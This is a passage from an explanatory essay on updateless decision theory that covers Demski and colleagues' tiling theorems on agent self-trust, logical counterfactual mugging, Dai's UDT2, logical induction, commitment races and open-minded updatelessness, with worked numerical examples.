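2. By Policy Fairness, the effective policy eff(π₀), which behaves the same way without any self-modification, is worth as much as π₀.
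3. By Policy Coordination, the action that eff(π₀) prescribes on o must look at least as good to the agent as m does.
4. But that action isn't self-modifying, so the agent didn't strictly prefer m after all.

In the mugging example, "install, then pay" is worth $45, and so is its effective policy, "pretend, then pay". Policy Coordination therefore requires the agent to value pretending at least as highly as installing. The agent with the 10% doubt values pretending at $40.50, so the assumption excludes that agent. But we wanted to find out whether the agent would value pretending that highly, and the assumption simply stipulates that it does, without explaining how the agent could have come to trust itself.

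Demski and colleagues make the same complaint about their own theorem. They say the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They would like the agent to reach this belief by reasoning about its decision procedure instead.

### The assumptions of Theorem 3

Theorem 3 has the same conclusion as Theorem 2, but it replaces Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination with five narrower assumptions. They are easier to state with some abbreviations. Let m be a self-modifying action that the agent can take on observing o, and let m̂ be its harmless double. Let o′ be the observation at which m forces a response, and b the response it forces. Then write

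- V(x) for E_p(u | π*(o) = x), the value of doing x on o;
- V(x, y) for E_p(u | π*(o) = x and π*(o′) = y), the value of doing x on o and y on o′.

Here y can be any action available on o′. Apart from m itself, x is always an action that isn't self-modifying.

We also need two descriptions of the later action. Let J be the response to o′ that belongs to the best pair, which is the y that makes V(x, y) as high as possible when x is chosen to go with it. Let S be the response that UDT 1.0 selects when it considers o′ by itself:

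S = argmax over y of E_p(u | π*(o′) = y).

| Assumption | In symbols | In the mugging example |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | m forces only the policy-point (o′, b), where o′ ≠ o and b is not self-modifying | Installing the rule forces "pay" on heads and nothing else |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | V(m) = V(m̂, b) | Installing the rule is worth the same as pretending to and then paying anyway |
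| Faith in Joint Argmax | max over x of V(x, J) ≥ max over x and y of V(x, y) | If the agent will do whatever the best pair prescribes on heads, it expects at least $45 |
| Action Coordination | p(S = J) = 1 | The agent is certain that the best answer to "heads" by itself is also the answer in the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | p(π*(o′) = S) = 1 | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 on heads |

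The difference between an action and a description of it matters most in the last three rows. When the agent evaluates V(x, J), it supposes only that its later action will be J, and it needn't know that J is "pay". Likewise, Knowledge of Decision Procedure requires the agent to know that it will use the UDT 1.0 rule, but not which action will result.

### Following the proof

The proof starts from the value of modifying and arrives at the value of the best alternative.

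1. V(m) = V(m̂, b), by Fine-Grained Fairness. Limited Self-Modification ensures that there is only one forced response to keep track of.
2. V(m̂, b) ≤ max over x of V(x, b), because m̂ is one of the actions that x can be.
3. This is at most the max over x and y of V(x, y), because b is one of the actions that y can be.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, that is at most the max over x of V(x, J). The agent no longer supposes a particular later action, only that the action fits the description.
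5. By Action Coordination, this equals the max over x of V(x, S), because the agent is certain that J and S are the same action.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, this equals the max over x of V(x). The agent was already certain that it would do S, so supposing it adds nothing.

So V(m) is no higher than the value of the best action that leaves the agent as it is. The agent might still be indifferent between m and that action, as in the theorem for UDT 1.1.

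In the mugging example, the quantities in steps 1 to 3 are all $45, so the last quantity should be at least $45. For the agent with the 10% doubt, that quantity is only $40.50. One of the last three steps must therefore fail, and the source of the doubt determines which one.

The agent might not be sure that it will follow UDT 1.0 when the time comes. For example, it might expect to panic one time in ten and keep the money. It then lacks Knowledge of Decision Procedure, so step 6 fails.

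Or the agent might be certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, but not have worked out what UDT 1.0 recommends, and so give "refuse" a probability of 10%. If it supposes that it will do whatever the best pair prescribes, it still expects only $40.50. The best pair is actually worth $45, so the agent lacks Faith in Joint Argmax, and step 4 fails.

Finally, the agent might know that paying belongs to the best pair, but think that its later self could reach a different answer by considering "heads" alone. This could happen if the later self assumed that the rule was already installed. Paying and refusing would then seem equally good, because the rule would make the agent pay either way, and a careless way of breaking ties might select "refuse". Step 5 fails without Action Coordination, which excludes this possibility.

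Action Coordination assumes that the agent's choices fit together, but it is weaker than it might look. In an appendix, Demski and colleagues give an earlier version of the theorem that uses Naive Action Coordination, which requires the agent to be certain that learning its response to one observation would never change its best response to another. The problem with the red and green buttons always violates this assumption, because green is best if the other press is green and red is best if the other press is red. The assumption in Theorem 3 can hold in this problem, as long as the agent thinks it is less than two-thirds likely to press red on the other occasion. Green is then both the best single press and part of the best pair.

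The earlier version has a slightly stronger conclusion in return, since it shows that m is no better than its double. Theorem 3 shows only that some action without self-modification is at least as good as m.

### How far the result is Vingean

Demski and colleagues describe Theorem 3 as Vingean, meaning that the agent doesn't have to predict what its later self will do. It knows only that its later action will fit the definition of UDT 1.0. This is an advance on the theorem for UDT 1.1.

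However, they admit that Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. Suppose a chess program will have two moves to choose from later in a game. If it evaluated them, it would give itself a 60% chance of winning with the first and a 50% chance with the second. It hasn't compared them yet, but it is certain that it will play the better one, and it thinks there is a 70% chance that this is the first. If it averages over its uncertainty, it expects a 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57% chance of winning. Faith in Joint Argmax requires it to expect at least 60%.

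The program may not know which move it will make, but it must value that move as highly as if it did. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

A logically omniscient agent would satisfy the assumption because it would know which action J is, but we would then learn no more about trust from the theorem than from the one for UDT 1.1. The theorem is useful for an agent with limited time to think, but nothing in UDT 1.0 guarantees that the assumption is true.

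An agent could plausibly know how well a choice will turn out without knowing what the choice will be. A woman who has used the same accountant for ten years may have a good idea of how much tax he will save her next year without knowing which deductions he will claim. But her estimate comes from his record and will usually be a little wrong. Comparable results exist for beliefs. The reasoner in *Logical Induction* (2016) learns to bring its current expectations into line with what it expects its later ones to be. Theorem 3 assumes that the agent's estimate is already high enough and doesn't specify how the agent arrived at it.

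The estimate also doesn't have to be accurate. Faith in Joint Argmax is an inequality, so an agent that overrates its later choices satisfies it too. A chess program that expected to win 90% of its games with whatever move it picked would not choose to modify itself, however badly it played. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which an agent will trust its later decisions, but that trust may be misplaced, like that of the procrastinator who keeps leaving the letter for tomorrow.

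The result also falls short of the case of Deep Blue and its programmers because the earlier and later stages in Theorem 3 both use the prior p. The later stage may finish a comparison that the earlier one hadn't made, but it evaluates the options using the same beliefs. The theorem doesn't cover a successor that understands the world better than the agent that built it.

### Other limits

The Limited Self-Modification assumption excludes most of the changes that people worry about. A rule to pay on heads changes one policy-point, but switching to a different decision theory, or removing a safeguard that matters in many situations, would change many at once, so Theorem 3 doesn't apply to either. Demski and colleagues suspect that the assumption could be much weaker, but they think some limit will remain for agents that learn from experience. A permanent change can affect infinitely many later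 choices, so the agent will never have seen all the consequences.

The proof also relies heavily on the agent's ability to reason about itself. Several assumptions put one expectation inside another, so the agent needs beliefs about its own beliefs, which can easily lead to contradictions. In 2013, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and others proposed a framework for handling such beliefs consistently. Demski and colleagues think using this framework would improve their result, but the theorem would still be somewhat unrealistic because no real computer could run the framework.

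They present all their proofs as "mathematical sketches" for others to develop. The proof of Theorem 3 cites two assumptions, "Generalized Faith in Argmax" and "Weak Action Coordination", by names that don't appear in the list of assumptions, though the context makes clear which ones they mean. The paper came out of ILIAD, an alignment conference whose organisers also publish a journal. *Proceedings of ILIAD* says the journal is meant to connect academia with the online Alignment Forum, and that it pays reviewers, who write abstracts for the papers.

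### Demski's later work

The theorems are part of a longer project that Demski describes in *Seeking Collaborators*. He treats self-trust as the main obstacle to avoiding harmful self-modification, so finding tiling results mostly means finding conditions for trust. *Understanding Trust Overview Presentations* reports that he worked on this agenda from January 2025 with four students, including Hsia and Rapoport, through the AI Safety Camp programme.

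Demski's second paper on the subject, *Communication & Trust*, appeared in 2025. According to his notes on writing it (2025), the idea began with a conference talk, after which Garrabrant suggested improving the theorems by letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate. Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and he restarted the formal version several times.

In *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, Demski (2026) calls the second paper an incremental improvement. The first paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class, with known effects that were certain to occur. In the second, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. This seems more realistic, since a robot that only pretends to rewire itself might still slip with the soldering iron and damage its circuits.

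In the mugging example, suppose doing nothing has a 1% chance of disrupting the agent's later choice, and a disrupted agent refuses to pay. Doing nothing is then worth $44.55. Whether installing the rule is better depends on how likely the installation is to go wrong, so the agent can no longer treat one option as risky and the others as perfectly safe.

### Learning to estimate the value of a later choice

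*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a 2026 draft, tries to replace Faith in Joint Argmax with something an agent could learn. Nobody appears to have reviewed it. It is on the personal website of Ed, presumably its author, who gives no surname and describes himself as a researcher in alignment and quantitative finance. He says he is doing a PhD in mathematics at "the National Academy of Sciences", but doesn't say which country's.

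The draft's first result is easy to check. If the agent's estimate in step 4 of the proof is too low by at most ε, the agent values modifying itself at most ε more than leaving itself unchanged, because the later steps are exact equalities and add no error. When the agent in the mugging example hasn't worked out what UDT 1.0 recommends, its estimate is $4.50 too low, and it values installing the rule exactly $4.50 more than not installing it.

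The draft then considers an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from the results. It claims that the agent's average error over all rounds so far tends to zero. The agent may also misjudge which action is best or how likely it is to follow its own procedure. The draft claims that these errors also tend to zero on average if the agent's beliefs about rewards and about which actions are better meet certain conditions.

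But the average error can tend to zero even if the errors never stop. Suppose the agent undervalues its later choice by $4.50 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and makes no error in the other rounds. After 10,000 rounds, it has made 100 errors, which average 4.5 cents per round. In each of those 100 rounds, it would still have preferred modifying itself by a margin of $4.50, and it takes only one such round for the agent to make a permanent modification.

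In its main version, the result also requires "branch independence": the agent's choice at one observation must not be evidence about its choice at the other. The draft shows why with an example in which one action is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's other choice, and a second action is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better by 0.1 whatever the other choice is. But if taking the first action goes with the worse other choice and taking the second goes with the better one, the actions are worth 0.2 and 0.8, so the agent prefers the second.

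This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Branch independence rules out such links between the agent's own choices, which is a strong restriction for a theory designed for agents whose choices are linked. The draft describes branch independence as the only outside assumption left, but the theorem also requires one action to be best whatever the agent does at the other observation, which excludes the red and green buttons case.

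The draft offers two ways to do without branch independence. One is to accept a policy that may not be the best overall. The agent then only needs to check that its chosen action is at least as good as the alternatives, whatever it does at the other observation. The theorem applies only when this is true.

The other is for the agent to commit itself to exploring. It tries every combination of actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. It can find out what a modification would be worth without modifying itself, because by Fine-Grained Fairness it can try the harmless double together with the forced response. However, exploring works only if the average reward from each combination stays the same, and it can't help an agent that decides only once, as in counterfactual mugging.

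The draft keeps Limited Self-Modification and assumes that the agent and its successor share a single set of beliefs. It leaves open what happens when the successor has its own. Demski wants to study a related question by modelling trust between agents that do update, according to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The model would use one idealised reasoner to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress in AI, and would examine when one should trust the other.

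## What the agent should ignore when its computing time is limited

Under UDT, an agent judges its choices by its prior, whatever it has since observed. But a limited agent also learns by thinking. A chess program that searches for an hour changes its beliefs about which move is best without seeing anything new on the board. Ignoring the new beliefs because it didn't hold them at the start would make the search pointless, but an agent that acts on everything it works out could lose the benefits of being updateless.

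### A coin made of arithmetic

Suppose that Omega plays counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is even, Omega pays $100 if the agent would have paid had it been odd. An agent that hasn't computed the digit can reasonably give each answer a probability of 0.5, so paying is worth $45, as with an ordinary coin. (To show that it hasn't picked a digit that suits it, Omega could ask the agent for a large number before explaining the game, and use the digit at that position.)

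Now the agent computes the digit and finds that it is odd. Should it still pay?

Dai's formula for UDT 1.0 doesn't settle this, because he didn't specify how long the mathematical intuition can run. If it runs long enough to compute the digit, it assigns "odd" a probability of 1. Paying is then worth −$10, so the agent refuses, even though it has never updated on an observation. If the intuition stops earlier, the agent pays.

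One argument for paying starts with a programmer who must build a successor to play this game for her. She has no time to compute the digit, but her successor will. She expects $45 from a successor that pays and nothing from one that refuses, so she wants it to pay even if the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The same argument applies if the programmer and the successor are two stages of one agent. An agent that updates on its own calculations will therefore want to constrain its later choices before it calculates, so it doesn't tile.

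The argument against paying is that an odd digit could not have been even, so the $100 exists only in a mathematically impossible world. It is hard to see why anyone should give up real money for that. The first digit of pi after the decimal point is 1, and few people would hand over $10 because Omega promised to reward them if 1 were even.

Demski finds the case for paying compelling when the digit is very far into pi, and less compelling for digits nearer the beginning. He suspects this has something to do with frequencies. If Omega played the game with a thousand distant digits, about half would be even, so an agent that always paid would average about $45 a game. No similar argument supports 50:50 odds on a digit that everyone knows.

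The agent would pay after doing the calculation only if it had a "logical prior" that still gave some weight to a statement it had disproved. A LessWrong contributor who had worked on the problem reported that nearly all of several attempts to define such a prior had failed.

### When more time makes things worse

How long an agent thinks can also affect what other agents do. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Dai describes two UDT agents, A and B, who play the prisoner's dilemma once. A must decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps of computation. B has 3^^^3 steps, a number equal to a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion 3s. Both agents know both limits.

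B looks for proofs about what would follow from cooperating and from defecting. With so much computing time, it is likely to simulate A and find out A's move. Once B takes that move as given, it defects, just as a CDT agent would. If A foresees this, it defects too, and they get 1 each instead of 2. Dai called this the problem of "unintentional simulation", because B can end up simulating A just by thinking carefully about its own options.

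Gary Drescher, who worked on decision theory with Dai and others, had posed a similar puzzle in which an agent in Newcomb's problem has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. Dai added two more variants in 2010:

- Omega simulates the agent for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and fills box B only if the simulation chooses one box within that time. The agent itself has 10²⁰⁰ steps. If it thinks for too long, B will be empty, even if it eventually takes one box.
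- Omega shows the agent a million boxes and lets it choose one. Omega has spent 10¹⁰⁰ steps, and used any shortcuts it could find, to predict the choice, and has put $1 million in every box except the predicted one. The agent has slightly longer to decide than Omega had, but can't see how Omega made its prediction.

The agent needs to be easy to predict in the first variant and hard to predict in the second. Two agents with the same policy could get very different results in either variant, because one might reach its answer sooner or by a more obvious route. UDT 1.1 can't take this into account, since it considers only which policy to implement. The tiling theorems also describe an agent only by its policy, so they leave out the effects of how long it thinks.

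### UDT2

In January 2011, Dai sketched a remedy on a private mailing list and called it UDT2. A UDT2 agent chooses which program to turn itself into and when, rather than choosing an action or a policy.

The mathematical intuition runs continuously, refining its estimates. The agent periodically interrupts it and asks, for each program T, what would follow if the agent's own program S, on observing o, became T at that moment. The agent picks the T with the highest expected utility and returns T's output for o. One candidate T lets the intuition run for another period and then asks again, so the agent goes on thinking for as long as that looks best.

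In the prisoner's dilemma, A could turn itself into a program K, which works as follows:

1. Simulate the original agents A and B.
2. If both of them turn into K within a certain time limit, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

If B simulates A now, it finds that A turns into K. B can then easily prove that A will defect unless B also turns into K before K's time limit expires. B can get at most 1 by refusing and will get 2 by turning into K, so it does, and both cooperate. To meet the time limit, B has to give up nearly all of its extra thinking time.

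UDT2 could also solve the problem of the two numbered copies, who win only if they choose different letters. Both copies should become the program "return A if your number is 1, otherwise return B". Believing that the other copy will choose alike didn't help in UDT 1.0, but it helps here because two copies that choose this program will return different letters. Dai thought it reasonable to assume that their choices of program would be correlated. They would also have to avoid one choosing this program and the other its mirror image, perhaps by considering programs in the same order. UDT2 doesn't need UDT 1.1's built-in instruction to ignore the input until the end, and Dai thought this might make it a better starting point for studying bargaining.

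He believed that UDT2 also handled Drescher's puzzle and his own two variants, but he left out the details. In the first variant, it is fairly clear that a UDT2 agent should stop early, because becoming a program that takes one box immediately is worth $1,000,000 and thinking past the limit is worth at most $1,000.

When Dai reposted the proposal on LessWrong, he wrote that he was "not very happy with it currently". The only difficulty he mentioned was that he didn't know how to formulate it precisely, but there seem to be others. The agent has infinitely many programs to consider. B might also prefer to turn into a variant of K that demanded a better deal, and the two agents have no obvious way to settle on one version. The agent also relies on its intuition's beliefs at the first interruption, when the intuition has barely begun, so a bad early estimate could turn the agent into a program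 that it would have rejected a moment later.

### Beliefs that have had no time to improve

Demski and colleagues have the same difficulty combining UDT with logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

Logical induction starts from a traditional defence of the laws of probability. If someone's beliefs break those laws, a bookmaker can offer her bets that she will accept and that are certain to lose her money overall. The defence assumes that the bookmaker knows only what she knows but can see everything that follows from it. No limited reasoner could avoid losing to such a bookmaker. If he has computed the trillionth digit of pi and she hasn't, he can take her money however sensible her beliefs are.

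A logical inductor therefore only has to be hard to exploit. We can treat its probabilities as market prices, where a ticket for a sentence pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. The traders are computer programs with limited running time, and the inductor has to set prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time, the prices come to reflect any pattern that a reasonably fast program could find. For example, if no fast program can find a pattern in the distant digits of pi, a ticket for "this digit is odd" should eventually cost about 50 cents, long before anyone has computed the digit.

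However, this guarantee is about the long run, and the prices on the first day can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues call these early beliefs a "terrible" prior for UDT. Suppose the inductor starts by giving "odd" a probability of 0.95. A policy of paying then has an expected value of 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so the agent refuses, and it keeps refusing even after it learns that odd and even digits are about equally common.

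Using beliefs from a later day only partly solves this problem, because the agent may have computed the digit by then. Ideally, it would keep what it has learned about digits of pi in general and ignore what it has learned about this particular digit.

### Mugging with evidence

Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show that an updateless agent can make this kind of distinction with ordinary observations. The coin is biased, and every possible bias is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration tosses. There are two versions of the game:

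- **Version A:** on tails, Omega pays $100 if the agent would have paid on heads after seeing the same demonstration.
- **Version B:** on tails, Omega pays $100 with a probability equal to the total chance that the agent would pay, counting every demonstration it might have seen.

Suppose the agent sees ten tosses, all heads. With a uniform prior over the bias, the probability of ten heads is 1/11 and the probability of eleven is 1/12, so the chance that the next toss is heads is 11/12, or about 92%. We can now compare what the agent gains and loses, under the prior, if its policy is to pay after ten heads.

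| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain if the final toss is tails | $100 × (1/11 − 1/12) = $0.76 | $100 × 1/2 × 1/11 = $4.55 |
| Expected cost if the final toss is heads | $10 × 1/12 = $0.83 | $10 × 1/12 = $0.83 |
| Best response to ten heads | Refuse | Pay |

In Version A, the agent should pay if the probability of heads given the evidence is below 10/11, and refuse if it is higher. With ten demonstration tosses, it refuses only if all ten are heads, because even nine heads and one tail give a probability of only 10/12. In Version B, it should pay whatever it has seen, because being willing to pay after ten heads will also earn it rewards when the demonstration goes differently.

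The agent uses the same prior in both versions and never updates. In Version A, it acts as if it had updated, because Omega takes the demonstration into account when reasoning about what the agent would have done. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own thinking the same way, acting on what it has worked out unless it has a good reason not to. A poor initial prior would then do much less damage.

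In ordinary cases, UDT agrees with updating under the same condition, which is that the agent's response in one situation makes little difference to the others. But to apply this condition to thinking, we need to know what counts as a situation.

### What a thinker observes

An hour of thought changes many beliefs at once, rather than providing a single observation like "the coin landed heads". The agent's knowledge also includes which inferences it has made so far. Demski and colleagues therefore replace the observation with a complete list of the agent's beliefs, so a policy is a function from belief states to actions.

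UDT also needs a probability for each of these belief states, but at any given time a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences. A sentence that lists all of those prices is far longer than any sentence on the list, so the inductor has no meaningful price for the sentences UDT needs most.

Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification, in unpublished work, called Bayesian logical induction. It leaves the inductor's prices for "small" sentences almost unchanged and adds rules for the "large" ones that describe belief states. In simplified form, the most important rules are:

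- If the agent supposes that its beliefs tomorrow will be Q, it should adopt Q's probabilities.
- Its probability for any sentence today should equal the average of the probabilities it might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely it thinks each of them is.

For example, suppose the agent gives "the digit is odd" a probability of 0.5 today. It thinks there is a 90% chance that it won't finish the calculation by tomorrow and will still give 0.5, a 5% chance that it will have found that the digit is odd, and a 5% chance that it will have found that it is even. The average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.5, as the second rule requires. If the agent finishes the calculation, it can treat the change in its beliefs as an ordinary update on the observation "my beliefs are now Q". It can then use UDT to work out, from the earlier point of view, how it should act if it comes to have those beliefs.

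Demski and colleagues admit that the rules are too weak. An agent could satisfy them by being certain that its beliefs will never change, which would mean giving any discovery a probability of zero. UDT also requires the agent to have sensible beliefs about what would happen if it responded to a given belief state in a given way. Demski and colleagues suggest further rules that might help. For instance, an agent that believes all numbers have a certain property should believe it of each particular number, even one that takes a very long sentence to describe. They conjecture that some combination of such rules would let them adapt UDT 1.0 to limited agents and prove a more realistic tiling theorem, without assumptions as strong as Faith in Joint Argmax. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto did not produce a tiling theorem, and Demski and colleagues describe the version of UDT it produced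 as not very good.

### Soto's trade-off

After that work, Soto doubted that there is a simple rule for what to ignore. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he argues that an agent has to trade off the benefits of learning against the benefits of commitment.

If the agent lets its behaviour depend on the trillionth digit of pi, it can use the digit wherever it helps, but it will refuse to pay Omega when the digit is odd and so lose the $45. If it never lets the digit affect what it does, it keeps the $45 but can't use the digit for anything else. An agent with a complete list of future situations could get both benefits by resolving to pay Omega whatever the digit is, and to give the right answer if a quiz show ever asked about it. A limited agent doesn't have such a list, so it must decide how to treat whole classes of information before it knows what they will be good for.

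Soto thinks this kind of situation is common when agents bargain. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what her opponent does, and swerves if she has to, will never crash. But an opponent who knows this will keep driving. She might do better by committing to drive straight before he does. Even thinking about him can be risky, since she may conclude that he won't swerve, and then want to swerve herself. So each driver has a reason to commit as early as possible, based on only vague guesses. If both commit to driving straight, they crash. People who work on these problems call this a commitment race.

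Soto argues that the driver's opponent could exploit her in the same way if she learned everything she could and only then decided which information to use, because that decision would also depend on what she had learned.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning, because it responds to new information as its earlier self would have wanted it to. Soto agreed, and said that his argument didn't depend on agents being afraid to learn. An agent still has to use its prior to decide when its actions should depend on what it learns, and agents with different priors may decide differently and end up in conflict. He didn't expect greater intelligence to fix this, since an AI system's opponents may become more intelligent too. For example, improving a Go program makes it easier for the program to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of itself.

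A commenter proposed a simpler rule, under which an agent updates on its computations but not on its observations. This agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it could still pay in counterfactual mugging with a real coin. It would do badly with a logical coin, but the commenter doubted that such cases were common and pointed out that the agent could make a binding commitment if it foresaw one.

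Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, Soto replied that there is no sharp line between what we learn by calculating and what we learn by observing. The commenter couldn't see why this mattered for a program, where one can treat anything that arrives from outside as an observation and everything else as computation. That seems right for most purposes. Soto also replied that some agents might still gain by committing before they had thought, and that an agent that waited could lose out to them. The commenter was willing to accept some losses because the alternatives had seemed messy.

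This rule would keep an agent from acting on its worst early beliefs, but adopting it means giving up the idea that a UDT agent should never need commitments. In the discussion, Dai asked whether an agent that could adopt any decision theory would keep the one it had. An agent that updates on its computations would switch if it expected to meet Omega and hadn't yet computed the digit.

### Open-minded updatelessness

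Another response is to let the agent revise its prior without updating in the usual way. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, July 2023) considers agents that haven't thought of every relevant possibility. For example, someone playing a board game may not learn of a rule until the middle of the game. A closed-minded agent ignores such discoveries and sticks to its plan, while an open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of the new possibility. It then follows the policy that would have been best by that prior.

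The example is also a game of chicken, in which Alice faces a perfect predictor. She gets −1 if she swerves and the predictor drives straight, −10 if they crash, and 0 if she drives straight and the predictor swerves. A normal predictor foresees what she will do and makes the best response. Alice therefore plans to drive straight whatever happens, and expects the predictor to swerve.

But the predictor drives on. Alice now thinks she may be facing a "crazy" predictor, one that always drives on, and decides that she should have given this possibility a probability c from the beginning. Under the revised prior, her original policy is worth −10c, because a normal predictor would still have swerved. A policy of swerving if the predictor drives on is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is more than 0.1. If c is 0.05, her original policy is worth −0.5 and she should keep going.

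Seeing the predictor drive on gives Alice only the idea that crazy predictors exist. She never conditions on having seen it. If she did, she would conclude that a crash was certain unless she swerved.

Her open-mindedness can be exploited. If c is above 0.1, a normal predictor can foresee that if it drives on, she will have this idea and swerve, so it drives on. Alice then gets −1 against an opponent that would have swerved for a more stubborn driver. Macé and colleagues also define a version of open-mindedness that doesn't revise its policy when doing so would let someone exploit it. That version would have Alice drive on even if c were 0.5, when her policy is worth −5 by her own revised prior. They prove that no rule can always be both unexploitable and optimal by the revised prior, and they prefer the exploitable version.

 

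They leave open how an agent should choose its priors and handle logical uncertainty. They also expect that an open-minded agent would sometimes want to make itself closed-minded, for instance because other agents find a fixed policy easier to predict. Open-mindedness therefore doesn't tile in every environment.

Demski has defended a broader version of the idea. He imagines that Omega comes back a week after an ordinary counterfactual mugging and asks for another $10, based on the same coin toss. The prior still gives heads and tails equal chances, so a UDT agent pays again. If Omega returned every week, the agent would lose $520 in a year. According to LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, UDT works well in well-defined problems to which the prior gives a high probability, but in some senses it fails to learn. The remedy described there is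 to allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

Deciding which changes to allow is harder. One of the people who made the original proposal explained, in a comment on Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), that they had meant the agent to revise its prior either when it became aware of a new possibility or when it reconsidered how to choose priors. The agent that pays Omega every week has always known that the coin could land heads, so only reconsidering how to choose priors could save it money. The same is true of an agent that has computed a digit of pi.

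Soto doesn't think open-mindedness removes his trade-off. He thinks it helps to identify partial commitments that look safe given what we know about game theory. A defender replied that if an agent has specific reasons to think staying open-minded would be harmful, the theory can itself recommend stopping. If the agent has no such reasons, it would be arbitrary to assume some exist.

### Dai's doubts

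Dai has since said that he isn't sure UDT is on the right track. He thinks its main achievement may have been to show that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. The unsolved problems he lists include commitment races between agents that reason about each other, and the failure of the most obvious ways of making an agent updateless about logic.

He also doubts that every agent has a reason to adopt UDT. Suppose 90% of a population follow UDT and 10% follow CDT, nobody can tell who is who, and random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once. With the payoffs used earlier, a UDT agent that cooperates averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. If all the UDT agents defected, they would get 1, so they cooperate. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so they have no reason to switch to UDT. One commenter didn't think this counted against UDT, because it is always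 an advantage when others wrongly believe that their choices are linked to yours.

Other items on Dai's list concern people. UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which humans can't do, so it is unclear how they should judge whether their decisions are correlated with anyone else's. People also seem to be selfish in a way that UDT's utility function can't represent. Another researcher replied that a newer mathematical theory of learning agents had made progress on most of these problems and supported the intuitions behind UDT. Dai was not persuaded, because in his experience new problems tend to appear when an approach to a philosophical problem seems close to a solution. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how people solve them.
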